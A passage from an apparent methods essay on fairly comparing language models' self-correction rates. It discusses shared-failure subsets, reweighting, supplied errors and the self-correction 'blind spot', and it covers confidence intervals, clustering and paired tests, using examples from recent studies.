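Li attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which rechecking the arithmetic won't fix. The error types only partly support this. If every model repaired 36% of its calculation slips and 11% of its other errors, DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 would have the correction rates observed, but Haiku's would be about 20% instead of 29%. DeepSeek's rate after one review is also based on five repairs, so its deficit could be due to chance. After up to three rounds of checking and solving again, the gap is too wide to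 attribute to chance, with rates of 20.0% for DeepSeek, 60.8% for Haiku and 67.9% for GPT-3.5.

A stronger model doesn't always have the lower rate. Among Arimbur's seven models, first-attempt accuracy and correction rate were unrelated.

### Keeping only the problems both models failed

The easiest fix is to drop every problem that only one model failed and recalculate both rates. In the example, if the stronger model's 30 failures are all among the weaker model's 60, each model repairs 9 of the 30 shared failures. This needs no new runs, but it discards half of the weaker model's failures. The shared list also shrinks with every model added, so adding a third model can change the comparison between the first two.

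*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a stricter version to compare five models on 500 competition maths questions, with 32 answers per question. It keeps only the 131 questions that every model answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once. Every model can solve these questions, but the comparison leaves out those that some model always fails.

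Two models can also fail the same problem in different ways. One may have misread the question while the other made an error in the last line. Or one may have failed by chance on a problem it usually solves. Each model's resampling baseline on the shared list shows how much of its correction rate comes from such problems.

### Reweighting to a common mix

Reweighting keeps all the failures. The experimenter sorts the problems into difficulty classes, calculates each model's correction rate within each class, and averages the class rates using the same weights for both models. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates in towns with different age profiles. With half the weight on each class, both models in the example score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. With weights taken from all 90 failures (35 easy and 55 hard), both score 43%.

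The weights given to each class of failure matter more when one model is better at easy repairs and the other at hard ones, because the weights then determine which model has the higher average. The experimenter should fix them in advance and publish the correction rate for each class beside the average.

Small classes make the result unstable. The stronger model has only five easy failures, and with equal weights they determine half of its score. One fewer repair among those five would lower the score from 50% to 40%.

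The difficulty classes also have to be based on something other than the first attempts being compared. Extra first attempts are a good source, since *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found a 36-fold difference in recovery between tasks that a model sometimes solved and tasks that it never did. But a problem can be easy for one model and hard for another. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) looked for failures that a model could recover from with additional reasoning. Of the 992 such failures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 109 were also on the list for Qwen3-8B. Qwen may have solved the others on the first attempt or never solved them, but either way a single label of "easy" or "hard" would describe one of the two models poorly.

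### Starting every method from the same first attempts

An experiment that compares repair methods rather than models can start every method from the same stored failures, as Aphale and Singh's does. The stored record must hold everything a retry might use, including the failed program, its error output and, for an agent, the state of its environment. This design saves computation because the first attempts are generated only once. However, it can't test a method that changes the first attempt, and its results apply only to the kind of failure that the chosen first prompt produces.

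*Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* allows a comparison with and without stored failures. Its 275 tasks require programs that use ROOT, a C++ framework for analysing particle-physics data. One system writes programs from the request alone and uses error messages to repair them. The other first retrieves relevant ROOT code and tutorials. When one of its programs fails, a planning step decides whether to revise it directly, retrieve more code, or stop because the fault lies in the computing environment.

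In one of the two set-ups, the plain system initially failed 152 tasks and repaired 94 of them (61.8%). The system with retrieval failed 113 and repaired 88 (77.9%). These rates come from different failures, so the researchers tried to repair the retrieval system's 113 failures again using only error messages. Both methods started from the same programs, error output and background material. Repair with error messages alone fixed 67 of the 113 (59.3%), which widens the gap from 16 points to 19. The controlled comparison was needed to show that the uncontrolled one was close in this case.

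### Giving every model the same wrong answers

Models whose own first attempts fail differently can be compared by giving them all the same wrong answers to repair, which the experimenter can study beforehand. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that ten open models had made while using software tools, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They checked in advance whether each error could still be undone. They demonstrated a fix for 57 and proved that none existed for 15, while the other 57 stayed unknown. A low score on the errors with a demonstrated fix reflects the model's ability to repair them, but no model could have fixed the 15.

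Twelve models then took over from the same saved states. To complete a recovery, a model had to correct the error, finish the task, follow company policy and tell the user about the error. On 18 telecom and banking errors with a known fix, and with guidance on how to repair them, GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the errors but completed no recoveries. As Dokme and colleagues point out, most of these runs began with another model's history, so they don't measure only how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

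Taking over another agent's work is a skill in itself. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had agents finish tasks on a simulated phone from several starting points. The table compares GUI-Owl-7B, a model trained to operate screens, with the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Terra on the larger of two sets of cases.

| Where the agent starts | GUI-Owl-7B | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning of the task | 56.7% | 53.8% |
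| Just before another agent's first error | 40.4% | 46.2% |
| Just after that error | 27.2% | 42.6% |

GUI-Owl leads from a clean start and trails badly after an error. But it lost 16 points before there was any error to repair, probably because it was continuing from a history it hadn't produced. The error itself lowered its score by another 13 points, compared with about 4 for Terra. Without the middle row, all of GUI-Owl's loss would look like poor recovery.

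### Errors in a model's own answer and in a user's message

A supplied error can be presented as the model's own work or as someone else's, and this choice can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured the difference with 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. In one condition, Tsui started the model's reply with the error and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the error in the user's message and the model replied to it. Both conditions used the same question and the same wording of the error.

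The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right final answer.

| Question set | Source of the error | In the user's message | In the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | A simple slip, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| 1,313 GSM8K problems | GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into a worked solution | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| 448 harder maths problems | Real mistakes from solutions by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% |

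Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is zero if a model corrects errors in its own output as often as the same errors in a user's message, and 100% if it corrects only the user's. It averaged 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain it, since the models corrected the same errors when a user seemed to have made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

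Models can also rank differently depending on whether the error appears in the user's message or the model's own turn. On the harder maths problems, Qwen3-32B corrected 75.4% of the errors in a user's message and Llama-3.3-70B corrected 35.9%. When the same errors appeared in the model's own turn, Qwen corrected 8.3% and Llama 24.6%. Testing only errors in user messages would therefore make Qwen look far better at repair, even though Llama corrected more of the errors presented as its own.

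The model didn't write these errors, even when they appeared in its own turn. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that some models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the inserted GSM8K errors in a user's message, but 9.9% of its own mistakes from one collection of maths problems. Some of those problems were much harder than GSM8K, but leaving out the two olympiad-level sets raised the figure only to 12.4%.

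The likely reason is that an experimenter can insert an error into a problem the model finds easy, whereas a model's own errors cluster on problems it finds hard. A strong model can ignore the supplied answer and solve the problem from scratch. A correction rate on supplied errors therefore partly measures first-attempt accuracy, and it shouldn't replace a correction rate on the model's own failures. Tsui likewise warns that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

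Later results suggest that the blind spot occurs mainly in models that answer without reasoning first. Tsui found average blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. (Most closed models can't be tested this way because developers can't write the beginning of the model's reply.) In reasoning models the blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on.

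Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, used a different test to confirm that the label matters. They left a wrong claim in the model's earlier reasoning and asked it to check its work, either with or without a second copy of the claim labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. With the user label, GPT-4o's rate of openly rejecting the claim rose from 40% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53% to 93%. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B started at 77%, and no label changed its rate significantly. Each setting had only 30 cases. This measure also differs from a correction rate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Adding the labelled copy didn't improve their final answers.

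An experimenter who supplies errors should put them where they would appear in the real repair loop. Many loops return the failed program and its error output in a new user message, so the blind spot probably matters less in those loops than when a model has to correct itself partway through a reply.

### The sample size is the number of failures

Whatever the design, the uncertainty in a correction rate depends on F, the number of initial failures, and not on N, the number of problems. The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for small samples. For an observed rate p, its ends are

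[p + z²/(2F) ± z√(p(1 − p)/F + z²/(4F²))] / (1 + z²/F)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, Qwen3 32B repaired 8 of 20 failures, giving a confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 16 of 22, giving about 52% to 87%. Using all 164 problems as the sample size, instead of only the failures, would wrongly narrow Qwen3's interval to 33% to 48%.

The two intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that a difference is due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions from two separate groups, gives p = 0.06. With about 20 failures per model, even a gap of 33 points is only borderline evidence of a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50% and 60%, a study would need nearly 400 failures from each model. If the models solve 90% of problems on the first attempt, it would take about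 4,000 problems to produce that many failures.

The Wilson interval also works when every failure has the same outcome, unlike the standard error, which Ziliotto and colleagues reported as zero. One repair out of one failure gives an interval of 21% to 100%, and eleven repairs out of eleven failures give 74% to 100%.

### Repeated attempts at the same problems

The Wilson interval treats the list of failures as fixed, but another run would produce a somewhat different list. Running the whole loop several times from the first attempt shows how much the correction rate varies as a result. It also yields more failures, but they aren't all independent evidence, because attempts to repair failures on the same problem tend to have the same outcome.

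Suppose a model fails each of 40 problems five times, which makes 200 failures. If the outcomes for the same problem have a correlation of ρ, and each problem contributes m failures, the sample is worth about

F / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent failures. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 failures are worth about 67. If every problem is always repaired or never repaired, they are worth 40.

Pooling results from several models creates the same clusters. *RoboBugBench* (2026) tested three models on 33 bugs in robot software, and all three had the same result on 25 of them. A test that treated the 99 results as independent gave p = 0.0005 for the finding that crashes were easier to fix than wrong behaviour. When each bug was counted once, as fixed if at least one model fixed it, the totals were 6 of 6 crashes and 8 of 27 behavioural bugs, and p was 0.0027. The difference was still significant, but the pooled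 test had overstated the evidence. No two models differed significantly from each other (p was at least 0.21 for every pair).

Repeated runs are still useful if the analysis compares results problem by problem. *PivotOPD* (2026) replays the same 72 agent mistakes eight times each before training and eight times each after, for 576 replays at each stage. Standard training raised the recovery rate on 20 of the mistakes, lowered it on 4 and left it unchanged on 48. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about 0.15% of the time. That figure is based only on the 24 mistakes whose recovery rate changed, and more replays of the same mistakes could not raise that number above 72.

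### Paired tests on the same failures

When two methods start from the same failures, the analysis should keep the two results for each failure together. These are the results for the 113 ROOT failures:

| | Error messages alone repair it | Error messages alone don't |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and retrieval repair it | 62 | 26 |
| Planning and retrieval don't | 5 | 20 |

The 82 failures on which the methods agree give no evidence about which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the other 31. If the methods were equally good, each of the 31 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.0002.

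The *paired bootstrap* shows how large the difference might be:

1. Draw 113 failures at random from the 113, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both methods' results for every failure drawn, and calculate the difference between the two correction rates.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

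With 20,000 repetitions, the researchers got a range of 9.7 to 27.4 points around the observed 18.6. Treating the two sets of results as separate groups would widen the range to about 7 to 30 points.

If the data contain several failures per problem, the first step should draw whole problems. Lim and colleagues did this because every agent in their study had attempted every episode. The experimenter can also use this method to compare two models with different failures, by drawing from all N problems and recalculating F and the correction rate for each model every time. This accounts for chance in which problems each model failed, but it doesn't correct for the stronger model's failures being harder.

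Neither method corrects for trying many repair methods and reporting the best one. The best retry in *Detection Is Not Enough* repaired 18.5% of the training failures but only 12.3% of the test failures, and selecting the best result may partly explain the drop. A final comparison on failures that weren't used for the selection avoids this problem.

### Two outcomes for the same repairs

The 67 and 88 repairs in the ROOT experiment are programs that ran without signs of failure. A program passed immediately if it finished in time with clean output. Otherwise, a language model read the logs and decided whether it passed. Because a program can run cleanly and still draw the wrong histogram, a language model also compared each final program with a hidden, correct one and scored it out of 100, mostly for doing what the task required. To pass this second check, a program had to run and score at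 least 80. Scores for both methods exist for 85 of the 113 tasks.

| Outcome | Error messages alone | Planning and retrieval | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs acceptably | 67 of 113 (59.3%) | 88 of 113 (77.9%) | 18.6 points (9.7 to 27.4) |
| Passes the reference check | 44 of 85 (51.8%) | 56 of 85 (65.9%) | 14.1 points (3.5 to 24.7) |

The first outcome is the correction rate the loop was built to raise, and it covers every failure. On its own, it can't rule out that the better method merely produces more programs that run without errors. The second outcome makes that unlikely, since 12 more programs also performed the task well enough to pass. But it is weaker evidence in other ways, because it leaves out 28 tasks, its interval comes closer to zero, and its p-value is 0.023. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give the share of false repairs, because the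 two rows cover different tasks.

Both outcomes also depend on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It read the unclear logs, scored the programs against the reference, and planned the repairs for the winning method. If it tends to favor programs that follow its own plans, both measured differences are too large. Using a different judge, or having physicists check a sample, would show whether it does.

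### The case for comparing methods within one model

Comparing methods within one model avoids most of these compromises. Every method starts from the same failures, all of them the model's own, and a paired test can detect a smaller difference with the same data. A difference in the correction rate then comes from the repair method or from chance. Between two models, it can also come from the mix of failures, luck on the first attempt, or how each model treats an answer it didn't write. Each design for comparing models removes some of these causes but leaves or adds others.

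A method may help one model and not another, so researchers can repeat the paired comparison in several models and report each difference. Aphale and Singh did this in seven settings, which covered two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, four tasks and 354 failures. Feedback beat fresh tries by an average of 18.1 points (95% interval 13.3 to 22.9), close to the 17.1 points in their main experiment.

Someone choosing between two models can compare their final accuracies under the same retry limit or token budget. Both accuracies are calculated over the same N problems, so the paired tests apply to all N, and neither model gains from failing more of the easy ones at first.
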